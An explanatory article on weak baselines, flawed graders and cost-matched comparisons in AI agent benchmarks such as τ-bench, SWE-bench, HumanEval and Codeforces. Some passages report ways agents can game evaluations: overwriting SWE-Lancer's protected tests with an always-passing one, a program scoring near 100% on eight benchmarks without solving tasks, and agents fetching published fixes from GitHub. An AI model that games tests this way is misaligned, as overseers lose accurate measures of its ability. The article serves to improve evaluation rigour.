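# Weak baselines and inflated claims in AI agent benchmarking

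## What an agent's benchmark score is compared with

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions one at a time, such as running code, opening web pages or changing a database record, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an automatic test of success. The main result reported is usually the share of tasks the agent solves. That number means little on its own, so papers and product launches compare it with another score, called the baseline, and present the difference as the gain.

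A baseline is weak when a simpler or cheaper method, run properly under the same conditions, would have scored higher. An agent can score far above a weak baseline and still do no better than that method. Most of the criticism concerns the software that developers build around a language model, not the model itself. Their contributions are easy to confuse because every agent score depends on both.

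### Agents, scaffolds and graders

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. One mark of an agent is that the model directs the control flow, meaning it determines what happens next. For example, a bug-repair program that always asks the model to find the faulty file, then to write a fix, and then stops is a scripted pipeline, but it would be an agent if the model could open another file, run the tests again or give up.

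The software around the model is the scaffold, which some sources call a harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, list the parts of a coding agent's scaffold: the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way tool output goes back to the model, and the trimming of overlong conversations. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that a test of "an agent" tests the scaffold and the model together.

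A benchmark task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion of success. The grader is the program or model that applies the criterion. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of company rules and tools for acting on the company's database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the goal state that annotators had set. An agent fails if it writes "your flight is booked" without making the reservation.

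A checker is anything a system can use before grading to test whether a candidate answer is right, such as the example tests that come with many programming problems. A system with a good checker can throw away failures and try again. Without one, it has to pick an answer by some other rule, such as a majority vote.

### Counting attempts

Language models answer differently from one call to the next, so a score depends on how many attempts the system had. The single-attempt success rate is pass@1, and pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k independent attempts solves. If one attempt at a given task succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so for that task

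pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the measure its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 hand-written Python exercises. The paper shows three that their model Codex solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten attempts raise those probabilities to almost exactly 1, 0.84 and 0.05, an average of 63%. The formula is accurate only when applied to each task separately. Applying it to the average single-attempt rate for the three tasks, 36%, gives 99%, because that average hides how rarely Codex solves the third.

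It also needs the true p, which is unknown, and Chen and colleagues show that using an estimate of p biases the result. They instead drew n = 200 attempts per task, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts picked at random from the 200 is correct. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the benchmark's tests, which amounts to letting the tests choose the attempt to submit. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the tests chose, but only 44.5% when the researchers took the attempt with the highest average log-probability, roughly the one in which the model was most confident. Choosing with a perfect checker instead of by log-probability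 therefore added 33 points.

### The comparison points in use

Published agent results use seven main kinds of comparison point. Each one tests a different dull explanation of a good score.

| Comparison point | What it does | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing program | Returns an empty answer or changes nothing | The grader passes some tasks without any work |
| One model call | The same model answers once, without tools | The model could already do the task |
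| Repeated sampling | The same model answers several times; a vote or a checker picks one answer | Extra attempts produce the gain |
| Scripted pipeline | A program makes model calls in a fixed order | The steps help, but the freedom to choose them does not |
| Retrieval-only system | Looks up text and answers from it | Finding the right text is most of the task |
| Earlier agent | A published system attempts the same tasks | An existing system was already as good |
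| Person or reference solution | Someone does the task, or a known working answer exists | People already do as well or better |

Benchmark builders often leave out even the simplest comparison, the score of a trivial agent. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a program that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passes 35%. Their checklist for benchmark builders includes reporting results for trivial agents and for non-AI baselines. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met every reporting criterion. SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, came with neither kind of result, and BIRD, which tests database queries, had scores for human experts but not for a trivial agent.

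The amount of resources a baseline uses matters as much as the type of baseline. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a sound, asymmetrical rule for comparing them. A system can be credited with a gain only over a baseline that used at least as much of the named resource, whether tokens (the units of text that models read and write), dollars or calls. The gain can be denied if a baseline that used no more of that resource did equally well. The rule comes from an audit of nine studies of systems in which several model instances exchange messages. Of 123 comparisons in which such a system beat a single call, 53 lost the lead when the baseline was repeated sampling. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 15 of those 53 leads were distinguishable from noise to begin with, and six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits.

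### Three claims, three baselines

People use agent scores to support at least three claims, and a baseline that suits one is usually useless for the others.

A claim that one model is more capable than others requires testing them all in the same scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show why in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. The top model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. Changing the scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point range across the six models.

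Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. The evidence for this is mixed at best. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a statistical analysis across many benchmarks in which the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. Including some much weaker models would raise that ratio, though, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. The spread between scaffolds may also be shrinking. In figures collected in the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of software repair tasks depending on its scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, though over fewer scaffolds.

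Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and found that no scaffold led consistently. The OpenCode scaffold trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. Subtracting a fixed amount from scores therefore can't correct for the scaffold. The modest version of Zhang and colleagues' demand is that a comparison of models should hold the scaffold fixed or vary it systematically, and this applies whether the model or the scaffold turns out to have the larger effect.

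The claim that a scaffold adds something has to be tested against a simpler scaffold with the same model and budget. Developers of new agents make this claim most often, and it has held up worst when tested. On HumanEval, Kapoor and colleagues found that simple baselines that did little more than call the model again after a failure matched much more elaborate agents. Liu and Han also ran the same scaffold twice, a control that earlier work mostly lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. They calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

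A claim that an agent is useful in place of people requires a comparison with people who do the same task, with their usual equipment, at a known cost. Because "human baseline" alone can mean almost anything, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires developers to state the number of participants and their qualifications, recruitment, resources and working conditions. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who have good reason to exclude fluctuating prices from their measurements, from buyers choosing a system for a product, who also want to know the price.

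### An invented example

In this invented example, a company launches an agent that solves 60% of the tasks on a benchmark. A do-nothing program passes 20%. One call to the same model, without tools, solves 35%, and taking the majority answer from five calls solves 50%. Repeated sampling solves 58% when it costs as much per task as the agent.

The company can now truthfully report a gain of 40, 25, 10 or 2 points. The 40-point gain is evidence only that the agent does something. The 25-point gain is the one most likely to appear in an announcement. It combines 15 points from taking five votes instead of one answer, 8 from spending the rest of the agent's budget on more votes, and 2 from everything else the scaffold does. The 10-point gain looks more respectable, but the five calls cost less than the agent, so by the asymmetrical rule the gain cannot be credited to the scaffold. If the five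 calls had reached 60%, that would have been enough to decide against the agent, even though they cost less.

That leaves an uncertain gain of 2 points, or two tasks on a benchmark of 100. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs of one unchanged setup. There might also be a better way to spend the same money without the scaffold, such as a vote over longer answers, in which case the scaffold adds less than 2 points or nothing.

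The comparison can also be unfair to the agent. For a fair comparison, the baseline's 58% has to be a score for one final answer per task. If it is the share of tasks on which any sample passed the grader, the baseline in effect had a perfect checker to pick its answer, and the agent did not. None of the four gains supports the other two claims, since the model is the same throughout and no person took part.

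### An old problem in machine learning

Weak baselines were a problem long before AI agents. The best-documented case is recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 conference papers that proposed neural recommenders and could reproduce seven. Simple methods, once tuned, often beat six of the seven, and on one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody did best. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found the same for 11 of 12 reproducible methods. One cause is that when a new neural method competes only with earlier neural methods, it inherits whatever weak baseline they started from. The other is careless setup of the baselines. Rendle, Zhang and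 Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran an old method that others had reported at an error of 0.8197 on a standard set of film ratings. With careful setup, its error was 0.7633, slightly better than the best result published for a newer method in five years of work. The published differences had often been statistically significant, but a significance test measures the variation within one setup and cannot detect a bad setup.

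The problem persists. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading science journals. On 12 of the tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published deep learning method, though not all the baselines were very simple, as some were small neural networks. The median baseline covered 95.5% of the distance from a trivial predictor's score to the published score. In the invented example, the 58% baseline covers 95% of the distance from the do-nothing program's score to the agent's.

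Agents make comparison harder partly because they can spend almost any amount of computation on a single task. Kapoor and colleagues point to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. They see no apparent limit to the computation that can raise a score this way, so a developer with enough money can always buy some gain over a cheaper baseline.

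An agent also has many more parts that someone can set up badly. Liu and Han describe a comparison of five scaffolds by Zheng and colleagues, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In Liu and Han's own runs, OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points was associated with a single detail, which was that it did not continue a response that hit the output limit. The network connection is another part that can be set up badly. When Liu and Han first ran their coding tasks with web access, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and they had to discard those runs.

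## Programs that do nothing, and graders that mark wrongly

The simplest baseline is a program that does nothing, and its score is the benchmark's floor. On several well-known agent benchmarks, the floor is above zero because some tasks are impossible by design, so doing nothing is correct, and some graders accept empty or wrong output. Scores can also be too low because a grader rejects correct work or never runs. Either kind of error can create a false gain over a baseline or hide a real one.

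### Passing without acting

Some of τ-bench's simulated customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, applies the airline's rules and declines. Yao and colleagues' grader compares the final database with the goal state and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the task requires. When the right answer is a refusal, the goal state is the same as the starting state, and often the task requires no information. In those cases, a program that exits immediately passes both checks.

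A program that does nothing passes 6% of the retail tasks but 38% (19 of 50) of the airline tasks, which is how the empty responses in Zhu and colleagues' test outscored GPT-4o on the airline tasks. GPT-4o can make real bookings, which the program can't, so it can pass tasks beyond those 19. But it can also fail a task the program passes, by granting a refund it should have refused. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that it was less useful than doing nothing.

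Yao and colleagues prefer to measure how often an agent solves the same task in all of k attempts. By that measure, GPT-4o's score on the retail tasks falls from 61% with one attempt to below 25% with eight. The do-nothing program always exits immediately, so its score is the same for any k, and the stricter measure makes it look even better compared with agents like GPT-4o.

A program that dumps the whole database into the chat scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on retail, slightly better than a program that says nothing, because a few tasks check only that the reply contains certain text. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on replicas of websites, includes questions that have no answer. The language model that grades them marks an empty reply as correct, and a program that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports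 that in April 2026 the team's program scored at or near 100% on most of eight leading agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues found the τ-bench problem during a wider audit. They listed 78 benchmarks that leading AI companies had reported between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards, and narrowed the list to 17 widely used ones for agents. They based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 yes-or-no checks, on the faults and good practices they found in those 17 and on their own experience. They then applied the checklist to the papers and code of ten open benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults.

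The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity.

SWE-Lancer had a fault in task validity. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but the password only prevented agents from reading the files, not from overwriting them. An agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passes. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web software that some of the same researchers were developing, had a fault in outcome validity. One type of attack makes a database pause, and the grader looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking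 that the database had executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points until the researchers corrected it.

The line between task validity and outcome validity is not always clear. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing program on τ-bench as their example of broken task validity, but their own score sheet lists the fault under outcome validity and shows τ-bench passing every task-validity check. The distinction still helps in choosing repairs. Better tests would not have helped SWE-Lancer while agents could overwrite them, and isolating the agent would not have fixed CVE-Bench's log check.

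### Wrong work that passes

Outcome validity is hard to achieve when the output is code, because tests only sample what the code does. In KernelBench, a model writes GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, to replace standard operations in the PyTorch library. The grader runs the new kernel and the original operation on random inputs and compares the results. It varies the values of the inputs but not their dimensions or memory layout, so a kernel that breaks on inputs of another size can still pass. Some operations also give the same result whatever the input values. For example, the outputs of the softmax function always add up to 1, so the mean of n outputs is always 1/n, and a kernel that ignores its input and returns that constant would pass.

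To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write a test for each flaw. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on a collection of kernels that Lange and colleagues had published. The share of kernels judged correct was 31 percentage points lower than under KernelBench's own grader. Another model's kernels could do better or worse. Some of the failures are also debatable, since a user may need a kernel to work for only one input size.

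SWE-bench grades bug repairs with the software project's own tests, which can miss important cases. One task concerns how the plotting library seaborn fits a curve to data with missing values. The test deletes the same rows from both columns, so a patch from an IBM agent passes even though it stops with an error whenever one column has more missing values than the other.

*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and repaired the program that reads the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, this exposed 169 patches that had wrongly passed and changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions. On another subset, SWE-bench Lite, 18 of 44 positions changed. The top scores changed much less than these counts suggest. Amazon's agent had led SWE-bench Verified with 55%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%, and after the correction both had 53.6%. The original 0.8-point lead was already weak evidence that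 Amazon's agent was better, because scores on this benchmark vary by more than that from run to run.

A grader that gives a do-nothing program a score of zero can still accept unfinished work. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders with near misses, such as a reference solution with one piece missing. On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed.

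### Correct work that fails

Graders also reject work they should accept. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The agents operated websites or desktop programs, and the public records of the runs include their reasoning, actions and screenshots. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently judged all 150 runs. Without seeing the models' answers, two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure.

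According to the final labels, 23 of the failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task. One WebArena agent, for example, was marked as failing even though it had correctly picked out the five posts that recommended a single book from the ten most popular posts about books. In the other seven runs, the task was broken. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions about the open web, a search for restaurants ran into a test meant to keep out bots.

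The rate of wrong verdicts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the judges disagreed. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups marked 20.2%. The rate also depends on the grader. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, but five among 23 on WebArena. In all five, the grader's matching rules rejected a correct answer.

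Dong and colleagues sampled 150 runs marked as failures and found that 16 of them (10.7%) had succeeded. At that rate, an agent that scores 40% would lose about 6 points to wrongly rejected runs. Its true score could still be below 40%, because they didn't check how many runs marked as successes had failed.

Other audits disagree about whether graders more often accept wrong work or reject correct work. *Veritas* covers six benchmarks and found mostly wrong work being accepted. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite of tasks in which coding agents revive old software. Its builders found 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two caused wrong work to be accepted. *VeriCUA* (2026) used OSWorld to test a system that explores the computer to check an agent's work. The system passed 28 runs that the official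 grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

Wrong passes and wrong failures don't cancel out when agents are compared. A grader that accepts an untouched database helps the do-nothing program most. A grader that recognises only one route to the answer penalises agents that find another, and an agent with more freedom than a scripted pipeline could easily lose more this way than the pipeline does.

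### Episodes without a grade

The most instructive wrongly recorded failures come from a grader that never ran. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project of Kapoor and colleagues' group, publishes costs alongside accuracy. It ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist trailed by 13 points overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. The gap seemed to show that generality reduces accuracy.

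Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to how conversations ended. τ-bench grades an episode only if it ends with the agent transferring the customer to a human or the simulated customer replying with a stop marker. The Generalist worked through its task, sent one closing message and exited. If the Generalist had not already transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually sent no stop marker, so the grader did not compare the databases. HAL gave these ungraded episodes a score of zero, the same as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of the Generalist's.

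Liu replayed the recorded actions in the benchmark's environment, without rerunning any agent, and applied the benchmark's own grading rule. This raised the Generalist's accuracy from 30% to 43% and turned the overall gap into a tie. The tie is an average, and the Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, but leads by about ten points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

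A program that does nothing could also earn part of the recovered accuracy. Most of the gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, and an agent passes these whenever the database is unchanged. Tool-Calling was already getting credit for such passes, so it is fair to credit the Generalist too, but they are weak evidence of ability. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. It had made the required change in each of the 23 episodes behind that rise, so these were real successes that HAL had recorded as failures.

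The same audit found other errors that produced plausible numbers. HAL counted some model calls twice in its cost column, which exactly doubled the cost in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked. One entry listed at $149.98 should have been $74.99. HAL's records also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's, because the grader replays the reference solution in the same environment. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls but appeared to have carried out the complete reference solution.

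On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Liu found that grading old records with newer software can change the results. In one case the software failed to recognise a type of record and rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. This lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points, and the software still reported them as results. Even an announced and correct update to the grading of banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

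Liu's main remedy for the Generalist's problem is easy to implement. A leaderboard can print, next to each score, the share of episodes that the grader reached. Any reader who saw an accuracy of 30% with 51% of episodes graded would have had reason to be cautious.

### Correcting a score for the floor

If the floor is known, there is a simple way to adjust for it. Suppose that every agent passes a share f of the tasks for free and that a particular agent solves a share s of the rest. Its score is then f + (1 − f)s. Since f is the floor, solving for s gives

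s = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

The top score on HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* is 56%. With a floor of 38%, the corrected score is 0.18/0.62, or 29%. An agent that scores 44% drops to 10%. The correction widens the gap between the two agents from 12 points to 19, and the better agent's score goes from about a quarter higher than the other's to three times as high. The order of the agents can't change, because the same formula applies to every score. The formula magnifies noise as well as real differences. One task out of 50 is worth 2 points before the correction and 3.2 after it.

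The correction misleads when agents don't receive the free passes it assumes. It turns GPT-4o's original airline score of 35.2% into −4.5%, which is impossible for a share of tasks. On HAL's page, 13 of the 26 entries are below the floor. Some belong to the Generalist, whose missing grades help explain its low scores. A score below the floor is therefore a good reason to inspect the grading.

The formula is safer to treat as a lower bound. The agent with 56% passed 28 tasks. If those include all 19 that a do-nothing program passes, the agent solved 9 of the other 31, or 29%. If it failed all 19, it solved 28 of the 31, or 90%. The overall score alone doesn't show where the agent falls between these extremes. The formula also gives no credit to an agent that reads the fare rules and correctly declines a request, although that agent has done its job.

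The formula is also valid only if a perfect agent would score 100%. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, so no agent could score above 72% there. A better report would give two success rates, one for the tasks that a do-nothing program passes and one for the rest. This requires a record of which tasks the do-nothing program passed, but no further runs of the agent.

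### Repairs so far

τ-bench has had the most attention. τ³-bench, the March 2026 successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark, includes many corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and the original code now carries a notice that it is outdated. Free passes have not disappeared altogether. *Veritas*, which dates from November 2026, reports that 24 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench still accept an untouched database when the grader compares databases, though the grader's check for expected actions may catch some of these.

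HAL now warns on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. A second page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives results for the other 26. The highest accuracy is 59% on the full set and 83% on the clean one. The listed faults include wrong answer keys and impossible requests, which would mostly cause good agents to fail rather than let agents that do nothing pass.

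HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors that Liu had reported to them and posted warnings in October 2026, about five weeks after the report. In early November the archived scores and costs were still unchanged, and a volunteer's fix for the τ²-bench telecom error was still waiting for approval.

Dong and colleagues took their OSWorld runs from the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and 10 of the 57 failure verdicts in those runs were still wrong. SWE-bench Verified has been retired. Zhu and colleagues examined the versions of KernelBench and SWE-Lancer available in 2025, and they caution that later revisions may give different results.

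## Calling the same model repeatedly

Even when the grading is sound, an agent's score doesn't show how much its scaffold contributes. An agent may call its model dozens of times on one task when a few independent attempts by the same model might have solved it. Repeated sampling tests this possibility, and it takes only a few lines of code when the task comes with example tests. In several published comparisons it has matched or beaten an agent, but those results depend on a good checker and on tasks that the model can sometimes solve in a single attempt.

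### The HumanEval re-evaluation

In April 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reran three well-known agents on HumanEval. All three run the model's code and react when it fails a test. LDB debugs the program, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores a tree of alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues added three simple baselines, which no earlier paper that they knew of had compared with such an agent on HumanEval.

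The first, retry, calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops at the first program that passes the example tests in the problem description. It keeps the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, at zero. Retrying can still help because GPT-4's answers vary a little even then. Warming does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third attempts and to 0.5 for the last two. Escalation tries up to four models once each, from the cheapest to the most expensive (Llama-3 8B, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4), and moves to the next only after a failed test.

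Each system attempted the whole benchmark five times. The table gives the mean accuracy and mean cost of one pass through the 164 problems.

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and debugging | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing, GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | $2.19 |
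| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The best agent's score differs from the warming baseline's by the equivalent of a sixth of one problem, and Kapoor and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between them. Reflexion and LATS did not score above a single GPT-4 call, though the range of each agent's scores over five runs overlaps with GPT-4's range.

The costs differ much more. Warming costs only 27% more than one call per problem because it usually stops after the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues report that Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. The one exception in the table is the version of LDB that debugs with GPT-3.5, which costs 11% less than warming and scores 2 points lower.

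These results don't prove that debugging or reflection is useless. Warming left only about 11 problems unsolved, so no agent could have beaten it by much, and Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether such methods help on harder tasks like those in SWE-bench. But a high score on HumanEval is no longer evidence for these methods, because five plain calls to the model can match it.

Escalation scored almost 5 points below GPT-4 alone, even though its last model is GPT-4. The cheaper models sometimes wrote programs that passed the example tests but failed the benchmark's full tests, and escalation submitted those programs without calling GPT-4. It still beat LDB with GPT-3.5 in both roles, which scored 80.2% at more than twice the cost.

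### Independent calls against an agent on Codeforces

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) makes a similar comparison on harder problems. It uses 216 problems from the three difficulty divisions of Codeforces, a programming contest site. The problems appeared after the models' release, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

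They compared three ways to spend up to $2 on a problem. The first made independent calls, each producing a complete program. The second used a single run of SWE-agent, a coding agent that can write, compile and test programs in a terminal. The third split the money equally among three separate SWE-agent runs. They also compared the methods by number of model calls, with a cap of 50 per problem.

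Independent calls solved more problems at every budget, whether in dollars or in calls, across all three divisions and all the models. Dong and Shigida liken this to findings on debates between model instances, where a vote over independent answers explains most of the gain.

Comparing by dollars is fairer than comparing by number of calls. An agent resends a growing conversation with each call, so its later calls cost more, but Dong and Shigida reduced this disadvantage by using prompt caching, which discounts repeated text. Comparing by calls favours independent sampling because each of its calls writes a whole program, while an agent may use a call just to list the files in a directory.

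To find out why the agent failed, Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 classify its unsuccessful runs. The most common weakness, at 19.3%, was an algorithm that was too slow. A single call can also choose a slow algorithm, but the paper has no matching breakdown for failed calls. Another weakness, at 7.4%, was cycling through similar wrong approaches, which a fresh call can't do because it has no earlier attempt to go back to.

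The study's weak point is the number of programs each method could submit. Both methods used the official Codeforces judge as their checker. A problem counted as solved by independent sampling if the judge accepted any sampled program, so the score is a form of pass@k. The agent could submit programs, read the verdicts and try again, and its instructions were to keep trying until the judge accepted one.

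The agent probably used the checker less often than independent sampling did, at least when the budget was in calls. Independent sampling had a program checked on every call, up to 50 per problem. The agent could take only one step per call, so it submitted nothing on any call it spent reading files or testing code. With the same number of calls, independent sampling therefore had at least as many programs checked, and almost certainly more. With the same number of dollars, either method could have had more, because some of the agent's calls were cheap. Dong and Shigida don't report the number of submissions.

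This limits the result to settings where verdicts are free and unlimited. In that setting, independent calls were still the better way to spend $2 on these problems. The study doesn't show which method would win if each could submit only one program, or five. Testing that would require a cap on submissions, with the example tests as the only free checker.

The study also covers only one agent, SWE-agent, which is best known for repairing software projects. Dong and Shigida adapted it to contests, but they note that an agent designed more specifically for contest problems might do better.

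### Choosing a solver for a fixed budget

Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for deciding which solver to repeat. Suppose that one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A budget of B dollars pays for B/c attempts, and the probability that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(B/c) = e^(−rB), where r = −ln(1 − p)/c.

The higher r is, the faster the probability of failure falls with each dollar. Suppose someone splits the budget between two solvers, spending B₁ dollars on the first and B₂ on the second. The probability that every attempt fails is e^(−(r₁B₁ + r₂B₂)). Moving a dollar from the solver with the lower r to the one with the higher r always reduces this probability, so the best plan is to spend everything on the solver with the highest r. The derivation ignores that attempts come in whole numbers, which matters little if the budget is large compared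 with the price of an attempt.

For example, suppose a single call costs $0.05 and solves a task with probability 0.2, while an agent run costs $0.50 and solves it with probability 0.6. The agent is three times as likely to succeed in one attempt, but its r is only 0.916/0.50 = 1.83 per dollar, compared with 0.223/0.05 = 4.46 for the call. One dollar buys 20 calls, which have a 1 − 0.8^20 = 98.8% chance of at least one success, or two agent runs, which have a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance. To match the call's r, the agent would need to succeed 89% of the time at its current price, or cost about 21 cents at its current success rate.

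The rule also helps decide how long to let an agent run. Dong and Shigida studied one easy problem that Claude Sonnet 4 solved just under 30% of the time in a single call. When an agent worked on the problem, the cost of a run grew roughly with the square of the number of calls, because the conversation kept getting longer. Past a certain length, r fell, so starting a new run was better than continuing. Independent calls still had a much higher r than the agent.

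### Average success rates can mislead

Like the formula for pass@k, this rule holds only for one task at a time, so putting a benchmark's average success rate into it can give the wrong answer.

In the example, suppose the call averages 20% because it solves half the tasks with probability 0.4 and never solves the other half. Twenty calls then solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, so more spending cannot raise the score above 50%. If the agent solves every task with probability 0.6, its two runs still reach 84%, far better than repeated calls can do.

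*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's measured success rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

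Dong and Shigida avoid this mistake because their main comparison counts the problems each method solved, and their cost curves come from individual problems. A reader could make it by putting two average scores and two prices from a leaderboard into the formula.

When tasks differ, a mixture of models can also do better than the best single model, since one may solve tasks that another never does. But the gain is often disappointing because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculates that splitting the attempts on MATH between two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, would add 5 points if their failures were independent. The actual gain was 1.6 points.

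### When the checker makes mistakes

The 98.8% in the example also depends on having a way to pick out the correct answer from the twenty. Without a checker, the usual method is self-consistency, a vote in which the most common answer wins. Iyengar shows that, with enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct finds a correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems at least once, but the majority answer is correct on only about 43%. The samples come from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 answers to each problem and found many problems on which the model is right only occasionally, so a wrong answer can easily win the vote.

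Most real checkers are better than a vote, but they make the same two kinds of mistake as graders. Let t be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then one attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits the first answer that the checker accepts, Iyengar's formula gives its probability of success after N attempts as

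(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the checker has accepted at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore can't raise the product above a/s.

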